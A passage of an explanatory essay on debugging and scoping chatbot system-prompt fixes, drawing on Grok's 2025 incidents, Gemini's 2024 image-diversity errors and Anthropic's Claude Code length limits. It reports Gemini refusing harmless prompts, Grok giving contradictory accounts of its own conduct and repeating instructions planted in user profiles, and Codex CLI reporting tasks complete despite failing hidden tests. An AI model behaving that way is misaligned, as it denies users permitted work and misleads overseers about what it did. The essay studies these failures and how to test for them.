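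After the incident, xAI deleted that line from the published prompt. The deletion is better evidence of what xAI's engineers suspected at the time than of what caused the incident. xAI also suspended Grok's replies and removed the old instructions, so nobody outside the company could see the deletion's effect on its own. The blogger aicentral, in *How Grok was Freed*, took the deletion as a sign that this single line had been enough to cause the incident.

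xAI soon restored Grok's permission to make politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt allowed such claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". No comparable wave of Nazi posts seems to have followed. This suggests that the permission was not enough on its own to cause the first wave, but the evidence is weak because Grok was by then running on a new model with other new instructions.

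xAI's account has a similar difficulty. Hansen told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a prompt update in May had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The restored list contains almost the same warning, so at least one of the old instructions was probably in use in May, when Grok wasn't calling itself MechaHitler. xAI's statement doesn't give dates for the other ten. If the three blamed lines were also in use in the spring, something newer probably had to combine with them to produce the July posts.

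A combination of old and new instructions would explain both the mild weekend replies and the extreme ones on Tuesday. For example, the published line allowed politically incorrect claims only if Grok could substantiate them, while one of the restored lines prohibited links and citations.

xAI could separate these explanations by running the same hostile threads through the July model with four versions of the prompt.

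| Version of the prompt | If the old lines were enough | If the published lines were enough | If it took both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set | Few hostile replies | Few | Few |
| Published lines only | Few | Many | Few |
| Old lines only | Many | Few | Few |
| Both sets | Many | Many | Many |

Collecting 400 replies from each of the four versions takes 1,600 replies. If even the version with neither set produced many hostile replies, the cause would be something else, perhaps retraining or the missing warnings about X posts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that outsiders can no longer query Grok 3, so they can't run this test.

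### Tests of Grok from outside

The New York Times tested Grok's prompts independently while the older versions were still available. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, attaching system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the May 16 prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

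By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses, which lacked these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral.

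The reporters' test is much better evidence than a sequence of dates, because they changed the prompts themselves. But they swapped whole prompts, so they couldn't tell which line had changed an answer. Survey questions also don't show what Grok does in a thread full of insults.

Other researchers have studied how to detect such changes. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared the published Grok 4 prompt with a copy rewritten for the study to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Its method for auditing ideological bias seemed to work on this long prompt as well as on short invented ones, though the study tried only one rewritten version. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The two differed in which users they answered and in what they answered, but the researcher couldn't tell whether xAI had intended this or it was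 a side effect of training.

The table grades each link in the 2025 sequence.

| Earlier event | What followed | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for the death-penalty answers, February | Line to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Sequence only |
| Line to ignore those sources | Answers that avoided naming the two men | Developer's statement; removing the line did not fully restore the answers |
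| Removal of that line | Change of May 14 | Sequence only |
| Change of May 14 | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Developer's statement |
| Musk's complaints in June | Published lines of early July | Sequence, and Musk's public promise of a fix |
| Published lines of early July | Political answers further to the right | Independent test, but of whole prompts |
| Published lines of early July | Antisemitic replies about Hollywood | Sequence only |
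| Old instructions restored on July 7 | Praise for Hitler on July 8 | Developer's statement; ablation results unpublished |
| The posts of July 8 | Grok 4 gives "MechaHitler" as its surname | Developer's statement |

In the last link, Grok 4 found a meme about the earlier posts, so no fix was involved. The two lines from early July are the strongest case of a fix leading to a new failure, though the evidence that they led to the antisemitism is weak. There is good evidence that they led to the political tilt.

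Grok has since ranked Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus, in replies that Musk blamed on "adversarial prompting", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants*. In March 2026, it produced abuse of Islam and Hinduism when users asked for "vulgar" remarks. It also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of the club's supporters died, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's X probes 'racist, hate-filled' content generated by Grok AI chatbot*. Business Standard's *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that X investigated, but that neither X nor xAI immediately commented. None of these reports mentions a change to Grok's instructions beforehand, so there is no reason to count the episodes as patch-caused incidents.

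### Saving and reproducing the failure

A developer's first job is to save the failing conversations before anyone deletes them. After both the May and July incidents, many of Grok's posts disappeared from X, and researchers can't recover such posts later. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations with Grok on X, contains only post IDs so that deleted content stays deleted. A developer can remove an offensive reply from public view and still keep a private copy.

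The copy has to include everything the model read, including text that a screenshot doesn't show. thezvi warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions. In August 2026, users put statements such as "ASSASSINATE ELON MUSK 2026" in their X profiles and asked Grok to repeat them word for word, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. An engineer who saved only the thread would have seen an innocent request and a death threat in reply, but not the profile text that Grok was repeating.

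The developer should therefore store:

- the system prompt exactly as the model received it, including anything that other code added
- the whole thread, with images and profile text
- the search results or other fetched material
- the version of the model and its settings, such as temperature

The exact prompt matters most in a case like the July 2025 incident. Anyone who read only the published file would have missed the eleven instructions the code was adding.

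The next step is to rerun the saved conversations with nothing changed. A chatbot's replies vary, so one clean reply proves little. Generating ten replies for each of 40 saved conversations gives the developer 400 replies from which to estimate how often the failure occurs. The search results should come from the saved copy, because live results change from day to day and may include articles about the incident once newspapers have covered it.

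If the failure doesn't come back in 400 replies, some part of the original conditions is probably missing, and removing lines from the prompt would waste time. Running some ordinary threads also helps the developer estimate how common the fault is among ordinary users. The conversations that become famous are no guide to this because they are the worst that thousands of people could provoke, as thezvi acknowledged about his own examples.

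xAI did reproduce its failure in some form. After deleting the old instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and checked that the problem was gone.

### Removing lines singly and together

Once the failure is reproducible, the developer can start the ablation. Each suspect line can be in the prompt or out of it, so three lines give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. At 400 replies per version, the test takes 3,200 replies. A person judging each one in ten seconds would need almost nine hours, so the developer will usually score the replies with software and check a sample by hand.

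Testing only the full prompt and the three versions with one line missing halves the work, but it can fail to identify the cause. The invented figures below show why, using the three lines that xAI blamed, shortened to "offend", "tone" and "engaging".

| Lines in the prompt | Hostile replies out of 400 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offend, tone, engaging | 48 | 12.0% |
| Tone, engaging | 44 | 11.0% |
| Offend, engaging | 46 | 11.5% |
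| Offend, tone | 45 | 11.3% |
| Offend | 4 | 1.0% |
| Tone | 41 | 10.3% |
| Engaging | 42 | 10.5% |
| None | 3 | 0.8% |

Removing both "tone" and "engaging" lowers the rate from 12 percent to 1 percent, while removing any single line lowers it by one percentage point at most. In this example, either of the two lines is enough to make the chatbot copy the mood of the thread, so removing only one has little effect. With 400 replies per version, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four points, so an engineer who tested only single removals would conclude that none of the lines was responsible.

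The developer then confirms the finding by restoring the lines. Starting from the prompt with none of the three, adding "tone" raises the rate from 0.8 to 10.3 percent, and adding "engaging" raises it to 10.5 percent. Adding "offend" makes no clear difference. If a failure stops when an engineer removes a line, the reason may be something else that changed at the same time, such as the search results or the model version. Coincidence is much less likely if the failure returns when the engineer restores the line and stops again when they remove it.

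Lines can also interact in the opposite way. Suppose "offend" and "tone" are harmless separately but produce 12 percent hostile replies together. Removing either one fixes the problem. The engineer tries removing "offend" first, sees the rate drop, and deletes the line. The "tone" line stays in the prompt, and the hostile replies may return when a colleague adds another line that permits offence. Running each line by itself would have shown that the combination caused the problem.

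The number of versions grows quickly. All combinations of the eleven restored instructions would make 2,048 versions and need 819,200 replies. If xAI had included the two published lines as well, there would have been 8,192 versions. With so many suspects, it's better to begin with groups:

1. Remove the whole group. If the failure continues, the cause is somewhere else.
2. If the failure stops, split the group into halves and run each half by itself.
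3. If only one half causes the failure, split that half again. If both do, each contains a sufficient cause, and the developer must search both.
4. If neither half causes it alone, the failure needs lines from both. Keep one half complete while splitting the other, and then swap.
5. When three or four suspects are left, test every combination.

All versions should run on the same saved threads. If one version got nastier conversations, it would look worse for reasons unrelated to its instructions. Ten replies from the same thread aren't fully independent, so the real margin of error is somewhat larger than four points. Using more threads with fewer replies each would give a better estimate from the same total number of replies.

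An ablation may also show that no line in the prompt caused the behaviour. Grok seems to have looked up Musk's opinions because of its own reasoning about who had made it, so deleting instructions wouldn't have stopped it. xAI added an instruction instead, and it also said it wanted to fix the behaviour in the model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

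### Why the chatbot's own explanation is not evidence

Many people respond to an incident by asking the chatbot what went wrong. The chatbot usually writes a plausible explanation from what it can read at that moment, such as its instructions, the conversation and search results. It has no record of the calculations that produced its earlier replies, and no access to the company's log of changes. If the question suggests a cause, the chatbot will often repeat it.

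Grok gave several incompatible accounts of its behavior in July 2025. When a user accused xAI of changing its code, Grok replied that no code had changed for bias and that the updates improved truth-seeking. Another user reported that Grok had attributed its remarks on Jewish surnames to changes by Musk. On the evening of July 8, Grok blamed "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later said that the model was not a cause. After xAI published an explanation that blamed deprecated code, Grok started to blame it too. This doesn't corroborate xAI's explanation, because Grok may just have been repeating what the company had posted.

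A model's self-reports are more useful when they concern the text of its prompt, since the model has that text in its input. xAI confirmed that the February instruction about Musk and Trump was real. But a model can also invent a plausible instruction. In May, Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the wording of the change to its prompt, and Platformer warned readers not to trust it. Engineers at the company can check the stored prompt. Outsiders can treat the wording as a lead and check whether the model repeats it in separate conversations that don't suggest an answer.

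Sometimes the chatbot's explanation is the only one the public gets. After its August 2026 replies copied users' profiles, Grok called the episode a "prompt-injection glitch", and xAI made no formal statement. The label fits what users had done, but the evidence for that is their screenshots, not Grok's explanation.

The same month, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of gibberish. TechCrunch's reporters couldn't reproduce the fault and got no comment from xAI, according to the Ukrainian article *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026). The Grok account on X called it a rare, temporary failure and advised people to start a new chat or regenerate the answer. Some users had already refreshed the session several times and were still getting gibberish.

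## Limiting a fix to the requests it is meant for

A developer who knows what causes a fault can write an instruction to counteract it, but must also decide which requests the instruction should not affect. Image generators are a good example because developers have spent years correcting one fault in them, and anyone can see from the picture when a correction has gone too far.

### The fault that developers wanted to correct

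An image model learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the web, and tends to draw whatever those pictures most often show for a word. When OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April 2022, people noticed that it usually drew a "CEO" as a white man, according to Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

Tests of image generators from 2023 and 2024 found extremely one-sided results. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) cites the newspaper's earlier finding that Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available model, drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white. In *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every image showed a young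 white man in business clothes.

Newer models still have the fault. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri generated 3,200 images with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person" and "someone". Face-analysis software labelled 96.4 percent of the people as white. It labelled 93.7 percent of the people in Google's images as women and 70.6 percent of those in OpenAI's as men. For OpenAI's model, it labelled 99.2 percent of the people as men when the prompt was "a human being", but only 27.5 percent when it was "someone". The labels are estimates, and skin tones in Google's images varied more than the word "white" suggests. Still, the software labelled none of the 1,600 people in Google's images as Black.

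Whether a skew is a fault depends on the comparison. *BAFIS* (2026) found that some models drew more than 80 percent male faces when given German job titles. But for technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models drew a smaller share of men than the share in German employment statistics. A developer therefore has to choose a target, such as the actual workforce, the world's population or equal shares.

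### Adding words to the user's request

Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that developers should correct the training data instead of adjusting a finished system. But the data consist of billions of pictures, so changing the user's request is much cheaper.

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022) announced a technique limited to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique applied. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked.

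Users soon discovered that the system was adding words to their prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", presumably because the system had added that word to the end of his prompt. A similar prompt about a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

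The technique had a condition from the beginning, but it checked only whether the prompt specified race or gender. "A 1943 German soldier" specifies neither, so by OpenAI's description the system would have changed it. The 12-fold improvement wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it was only an increase in variety, and a more varied picture of the German army would have improved the score.

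In an example OpenAI published, DALL·E 3's rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene about tiny potato kings.

The rewriting also missed requests it should have changed. Baum and Villasenor found that the rewritten prompt for "a group of rich people" included "a diverse group", while the one for "rich people" did not mention diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition, though they don't affect whether variety is appropriate. Even with "diverse" in the prompt, slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed a range of people.

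An instruction that works on one model may do too little or too much on another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested whether prompts could increase diversity in images of five occupations. Google's Imagen 4 produced much more varied people, DALL·E 3's images changed little, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform result with another.

### Gemini's pictures of people in 2024

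Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Later that month, X users began posting historically inaccurate images it had made. One user asked for an illustration of "a 1943 German Soldier", and Gemini drew soldiers of several races. A request for a portrait of an American Founding Father returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. When a Verge reporter tested Gemini for *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman served in the Senate in 1922, and the article points out that such a picture erases the discrimination that kept women out.

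On Wednesday, February 21, Google admitted that Gemini was getting some historical images wrong. It stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation on Friday. Before the pause, The Verge found that the desktop version refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers, while the mobile app still drew them with the same errors. By then, Gemini drew almost only white men for the prompt "the Founding Fathers". Google may already have been changing the system, or the refusals may have come from the excessive caution that Raghavan later described.

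Nobody outside Google knows how common the errors were. Before the pause, a reporter for The Washington Post asked Gemini for images of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other ordinary subjects, and it produced white people.

Besides the overly broad tuning, Raghavan said that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts that it misclassified as sensitive. He gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as requests that Gemini should follow exactly. Critics had complained about both faults. According to the blog post *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Gemini answered requests for pictures of white people with a scolding but readily drew people of other races. Google said it had never wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

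Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, 2024). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the variety a "well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'*, 2024).

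Google took six months to restore images of people, instead of the few weeks that Hassabis expected. They returned in late August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, but only for paying users and at first only in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions better evaluation sets, "clear product principles" and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. Gemini still didn't generate images of children or photorealistic images of identifiable individuals. Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that some free users gained access later.

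Google didn't say in its announcement when Gemini would vary the people in a picture. The company may have written a better condition for the variation or dropped it altogether. Balestri's nearly all-white results from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in 2026 would fit Google having dropped it, but they came from a later model tested through the API, where the app's instructions may not apply.

### Did Gemini rewrite prompts?

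Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, and the company declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. An Associated Press story, published by WSVN as *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, called his account a "partial explanation". Several articles nevertheless treated hidden prompt rewriting as the cause, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* attributes even the refusals to it.

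Ars Technica wrote more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". It based this on what OpenAI had done and on an X user who had apparently persuaded Gemini to describe the process. The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse* describes an engineer who similarly asked Gemini for leprechauns and then asked whether anything had been added to his prompt. After some prodding, Gemini answered that it had added words like "diverse" and specified ethnicities. It may have been describing its real instructions, but the question was also leading. Zhang's unfinished sign was better evidence about DALL·E 2 because the added word appeared in the picture.

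Mitchell also suggested that Gemini might have generated ten images for each request and shown the four with the darkest skin. This could explain a varied set of doctors, but it doesn't explain the Founding Fathers well, since the software can only select from the images the model has generated. If one portrait in ten came out non-white, a batch of ten would contain at least four such portraits only about once in 80 tries. A single viral post may show that rare batch, but users reported many similar results. Words added to the requests would explain these results more easily, as would a change to the image model's training, which "tuned" could also mean.

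The difference matters for the repair, because a rewriting rule is much quicker to change than a model.

### One request through two rewriting rules

In this invented example, a developer writes a rule called *always vary*: "Add a randomly chosen ethnicity and gender to every figure in the picture." A user asks for "a 1943 German soldier".

1. The rewriting model reads the rule and the request, and picks "South Asian" and "woman".
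2. It writes, "An illustration of a South Asian woman serving as a German soldier in 1943, in field-grey uniform."
3. The image model draws this sentence accurately. It never receives the original request, so it can't notice the difference.
4. The output filter checks the picture for gore and nudity, finds none, and lets it through.

Every part of the system has worked as intended, but the picture is wrong.

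The developer then narrows the rule to *vary unless named*, which adds an ethnicity and gender to a request only when the user has named no person, group, place or period. The soldier's nationality and the year 1943 are each enough to rule out a change, so the image model receives the original request. It draws what its training pictures mostly show, which is accurate in this case.

The table tests both rules on six requests.

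| Request | What the picture should show | *Always vary* | *Vary unless named* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor | A range of people over repeated requests | Right | Right |
| A Black teacher in a classroom | A Black teacher | Wrong: may change the teacher's ethnicity | Right |
| A 1943 German soldier | A soldier who fits the period | Wrong | Right |
| The signing of the Declaration of Independence | The white men who signed it | Wrong | Wrong: the user named an event, which isn't on the list |
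| A doctor in Chicago | A range of people, as in the city | Right | Wrong: the place name prevents any variation |
| Tiny potato kings in a potato palace | Potatoes | Wrong: adds human ethnicities | Wrong: nothing on the list prevents the addition |

*Vary unless named* gets only one more request right than *always vary*. The developer chose difficult requests, so the table doesn't show how often either rule would fail in ordinary use. The table does show that the condition can fail in both directions. It doesn't stop the system from changing the signing of the Declaration, though a good language model might work out the period from the event. It also prevents a change the developer wanted in the request for a doctor in Chicago, so the original fault returns.

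The condition can also miss information from earlier in the conversation. Suppose the user first asks about a whaling ship in 1840 and then writes, "Now draw the captain." The second message doesn't mention the date, so a rewriting model that reads only that message may give the captain any ethnicity and gender, regardless of the period.

### Writing the condition and the exceptions first

The developer wrote the instruction first and then tried to limit it. Working in the opposite order helps, because the developer has to think about the requests before choosing the remedy. A third version of the rule might read:

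1. **Condition.** The picture will contain at least one human being whose ethnicity or gender the user has left open, here or earlier in the conversation.
2. **Exceptions.** Keep every trait the user has specified. For a real person, event, office or historical group, follow the known facts. For a present-day place, follow its population.
3. **Instruction.** Vary the traits that are still open.

This version handles all six requests correctly on paper. It also treats each trait separately, so the Black teacher stays Black but can be a man or a woman. But the developer wrote it with these six requests in mind, so passing them proves little, and it still needs to be tested on new requests.

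The prompt "a pope" is a useful new test of whether a fix's exceptions rest on accurate facts. The Catholic Church bars women from the office, so gender is fixed. But a Black pope is plausible if the user means a future one, because in 2024 observers considered several Black cardinals from Africa possible successors to Pope Francis. The prompt "a Viking" is harder still, because The Washington Post cites archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

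In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether looking up those facts helps. They built 756 test cases, each pairing a historical event with a group of participants, and used face-recognition software to check which of seven racial categories appeared in each picture. DALL·E 3 correctly included or left out 64.9 percent of the categories when the prompt didn't mention diversity. Adding a phrase that asked for diverse racial groups lowered this to 56.6 percent, and the average picture went from about 1.3 groups too many to 2.0.

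Wan and colleagues then kept the diversity phrase but added a step in which a language model used passages from Wikipedia to identify who had taken part. Accuracy rose to 68.6 percent, higher than with no diversity phrase. All the cases were historical, so the experiment didn't test how the extra step affects a request for "a doctor".

The same order applies to text. The travel company that told its chatbot to "Always mention current safety warnings" could have started with the condition that the user is planning to visit a real place. It could then have listed exceptions, including poems, fiction and history, before writing the instruction to mention warnings. The chatbot would then have left pickpockets out of the limerick about Paris.

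The developer can also turn each exception into a test. For the image rule, the developer can pair requests that differ in one detail, such as "a soldier" and "a 1943 German soldier", and check that the rewriting changes only the first. This would have caught the best-known Gemini error before launch. Testers who didn't write the rule should add their own requests, because these pairs can't catch mistakes in categories that nobody thought of.

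### Was the aim itself wrong?

Some critics would say that Google shouldn't have changed the people in users' pictures at all, even with better exceptions, because anyone who wants a particular ethnicity can ask for it. They would say that a company that secretly adds one is using its product to promote its own idea of what society should look like. Others who share Google's concern about bias also dislike the method. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist in 2022 that OpenAI's remedy was "a sticking plaster" that only made the system seem less biased.

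Google had reason to vary the people in its generated images, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for a person walking a dog hasn't said what the person looks like. If the developer does nothing, the person's appearance will depend on whatever pictures happened to be in the training data, and most users will see the same kind of person again and again.

The picture of the German soldier doesn't settle whether a chatbot should prioritise diversity, because both sides can agree that the picture was wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini Anti-Whiteness Disaster Is a Cautionary Tale About... Gaming?* distinguishes the decision to prioritise diversity, which people can dispute, from the historical errors, which nobody at Google wanted. One user who had posted the soldiers still thought it was good to portray diversity "in certain cases". A developer can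 delete the diversity instruction if it rejects the aim, but otherwise it still has to write the exceptions.

Aim and scope are harder to separate for a request like "an American woman". Users complained that Gemini responded mostly with pictures of women of colour. Whether that was an error depends on the target, which could be to match the American population, show every group equally or do something else. The developer has to choose a target before anyone can test the rule, and critics can reasonably object to the choice.

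A separate objection is that the developer rewrites prompts secretly, which would be a problem even if the rule had all the right exceptions. The developer can largely address this by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them change it.

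## Checking what one added instruction does to everything else

A conditional rule in a system prompt can affect replies even when its condition isn't met, because the rule is part of the model's input on every request. A developer who adds a line to a system prompt therefore has to check replies that seem unrelated to it.

### Why a rule doesn't stay within its topic

An ordinary program skips a rule whose condition is false. If a restaurant's website has the rule "if the customer is under 18, hide the wine list", that code doesn't run for an adult, so it can't change what the adult sees.

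A language model has no such step, because it takes the whole system prompt into account for every token it predicts. That text includes the condition of each rule and the headings that divide the prompt into topics. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, point out that a heading such as "Persona" is only a writing convention and doesn't stop the text below it from affecting the model's behaviour elsewhere. Models learn in training to respect conditions and headings, and mostly do, but nothing guarantees it.

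Instructions in a prompt can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. According to *Arbiter* (2026), the system prompts of coding agents (AI tools that write and edit software) run from 245 to 1,490 lines. One section may tell the agent to always use a certain tool for to-do lists while another forbids it. The model then follows one or the other, and the developer gets no error message.

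### The Claude Code length limits of April 2026

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, 2026, wrote much longer answers than its predecessor. Anthropic says the extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. A few weeks before the release, the company began adapting Claude Code to the new model. It tried to shorten the output through training, display changes, and a new line in the system prompt.

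Claude Code calls tools, for example to open a file or run a test, and writes remarks between the calls. The new line told it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limited final replies to 100 words. Only the limit on final replies had an exception, for when "the task requires more detail".

Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code by then, and as part of that work engineers ran ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after its release.

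Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, explain how the limits did harm, or list the other prompt changes that contributed to it. One plausible explanation for the harm is that a model bases its next step partly on what it has already written, and a 25-word remark is long enough to mention one possible cause of a bug but too short to compare three.

Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The company has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the intended model. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

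*SlopCodeBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in other models when it tested a prompt that listed kinds of wordy and over-engineered code for the agent to avoid. The prompt reduced verbosity by 27.5 percent on GPT 5.4, 32.8 percent on GPT 5.3 Codex and 35.6 percent on GPT 5.5, but the share of tasks that passed the strictest check fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. That prompt was about the code itself, while Anthropic's limits applied to the text around it.

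InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the withdrawal. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic withdrew, so they may have come from other instructions.

Anthropic had planned this change to a programming tool and didn't have to release it within hours. It is still relevant to emergency patches because the conditions for catching the fault were unusually good. The engineers had weeks to test one short line, and code is easier to check than conversation because it either passes its tests or doesn't. If a chatbot's everyday advice became 3 percent worse, users might never notice. A developer might accept that loss for a day to stop a chatbot from insulting people, but it would need a broad test to find out about the loss.

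### How three changes hid one another

The length limits were the last of three changes that made Claude Code worse that spring. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long thinking made the program look frozen. Anthropic reversed that change on April 7 after users complained.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make sessions resume faster by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the program to keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

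The lower default affected people who hadn't chosen their own setting, while the bug affected people who returned to a session after a long break. Anthropic saw what looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anyone who checked whether complaints stopped after April 7 could have wrongly concluded that the default had been harmless, because the bug stayed active for another three days. The length limits came six days after the bug fix, so users who had just seen Claude Code recover had a new reason to complain.

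Anthropic's staff were less likely to notice these faults because many of them used different versions from the public. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit sooner and do less research beforehand. Any of several changes could produce that pattern, so outsiders could measure the decline but not separate its causes.

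### Experiments with added rules

Lin and Liu tested whether an irrelevant addition to one part of a prompt can affect another part. They used a job-search agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that rates how well a candidate's background matches a job on a scale from 1 to 5. They ran four versions of the prompt three times on each of 12 job descriptions, for 144 trials.

| Change to the prompt | Average change in the score | 95 percent interval |
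|---|---|---|
| 200 lines on evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| A "Professional Chef" entry in the list of job types, with a note on evaluating chefs | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| New headings, emoji and order of sections | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

The chef entry raised the scores for 8 of the 12 jobs, although none of them was for a chef. The effect was small, and no recommendation changed. The entry was not fully isolated from the other jobs, because it went into the list the agent uses to classify jobs before scoring them. The 200 lines about recipes had no detectable effect, but an experiment with only 12 jobs could have missed a small one.

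A rule can do much more damage when it conflicts with another. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules to read before a series of small programming projects, then checked their work with hidden tests. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex CLI fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. The pass rates of the other three agents, including Claude Code, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

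Dhuri traced the difference to two rules. One asked for idempotency keys, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for such keys. Codex CLI added them anyway, while the other agents kept to the task. When Codex CLI received a neutral file of the same length, it passed 100 percent of the tests, so the extra text alone wasn't the problem.

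Codex CLI also wrote its own tests, and its code passed them. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. The experiment includes only one run of each combination, and those 11 steps came from only four projects. Dhuri also decided that the task should take priority over the rule about keys, and another engineer might have given the rule priority, as Codex CLI did.

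Even a rule the model already follows can make it fail. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, collected problems a model had solved and described features of each correct answer, such as length, style and method. They added five of these descriptions to each problem as requirements and asked the model to solve it again. The model could have met all five by repeating its first answer.

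With added requirements, all 21 models failed some of the mathematics, question-answering and programming problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4 percent of its problems again on average, while GLM-Z1-32B solved only 38.2 percent of its programming problems again. When smaller models received one type of requirement at a time, length limits did slightly more harm than any other type. The models solved 77.2 percent of their problems again under length limits, compared with 85.0 percent under requirements about structure.

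To check whether the requirements caused the whole loss, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to the same length as the versions with requirements, but without adding any. Averaged over the six models tested this way, performance fell by 5.4 percentage points with the rewording and by 10.6 with the requirements, so about half of the loss could come from any change to the wording. The strongest models lost little in mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7 percent of its successes there.

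In another of their experiments, models had to include specified keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. The models met more than 94 percent of these requirements on average, but solved only 84 percent of the problems they had solved without them. A developer who checked only whether the chatbot obeyed the new rule would have missed most of the damage.

The same kind of addition can also help one task and harm another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested general-purpose rules on two small, older models, with 30 cases for each task. When Commey appended the rules to the user's message, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 26 correct cases to 9 on a task that required answering from supplied documents and citing them. Stricter rules about the output format, however, improved both models' results at extracting data.

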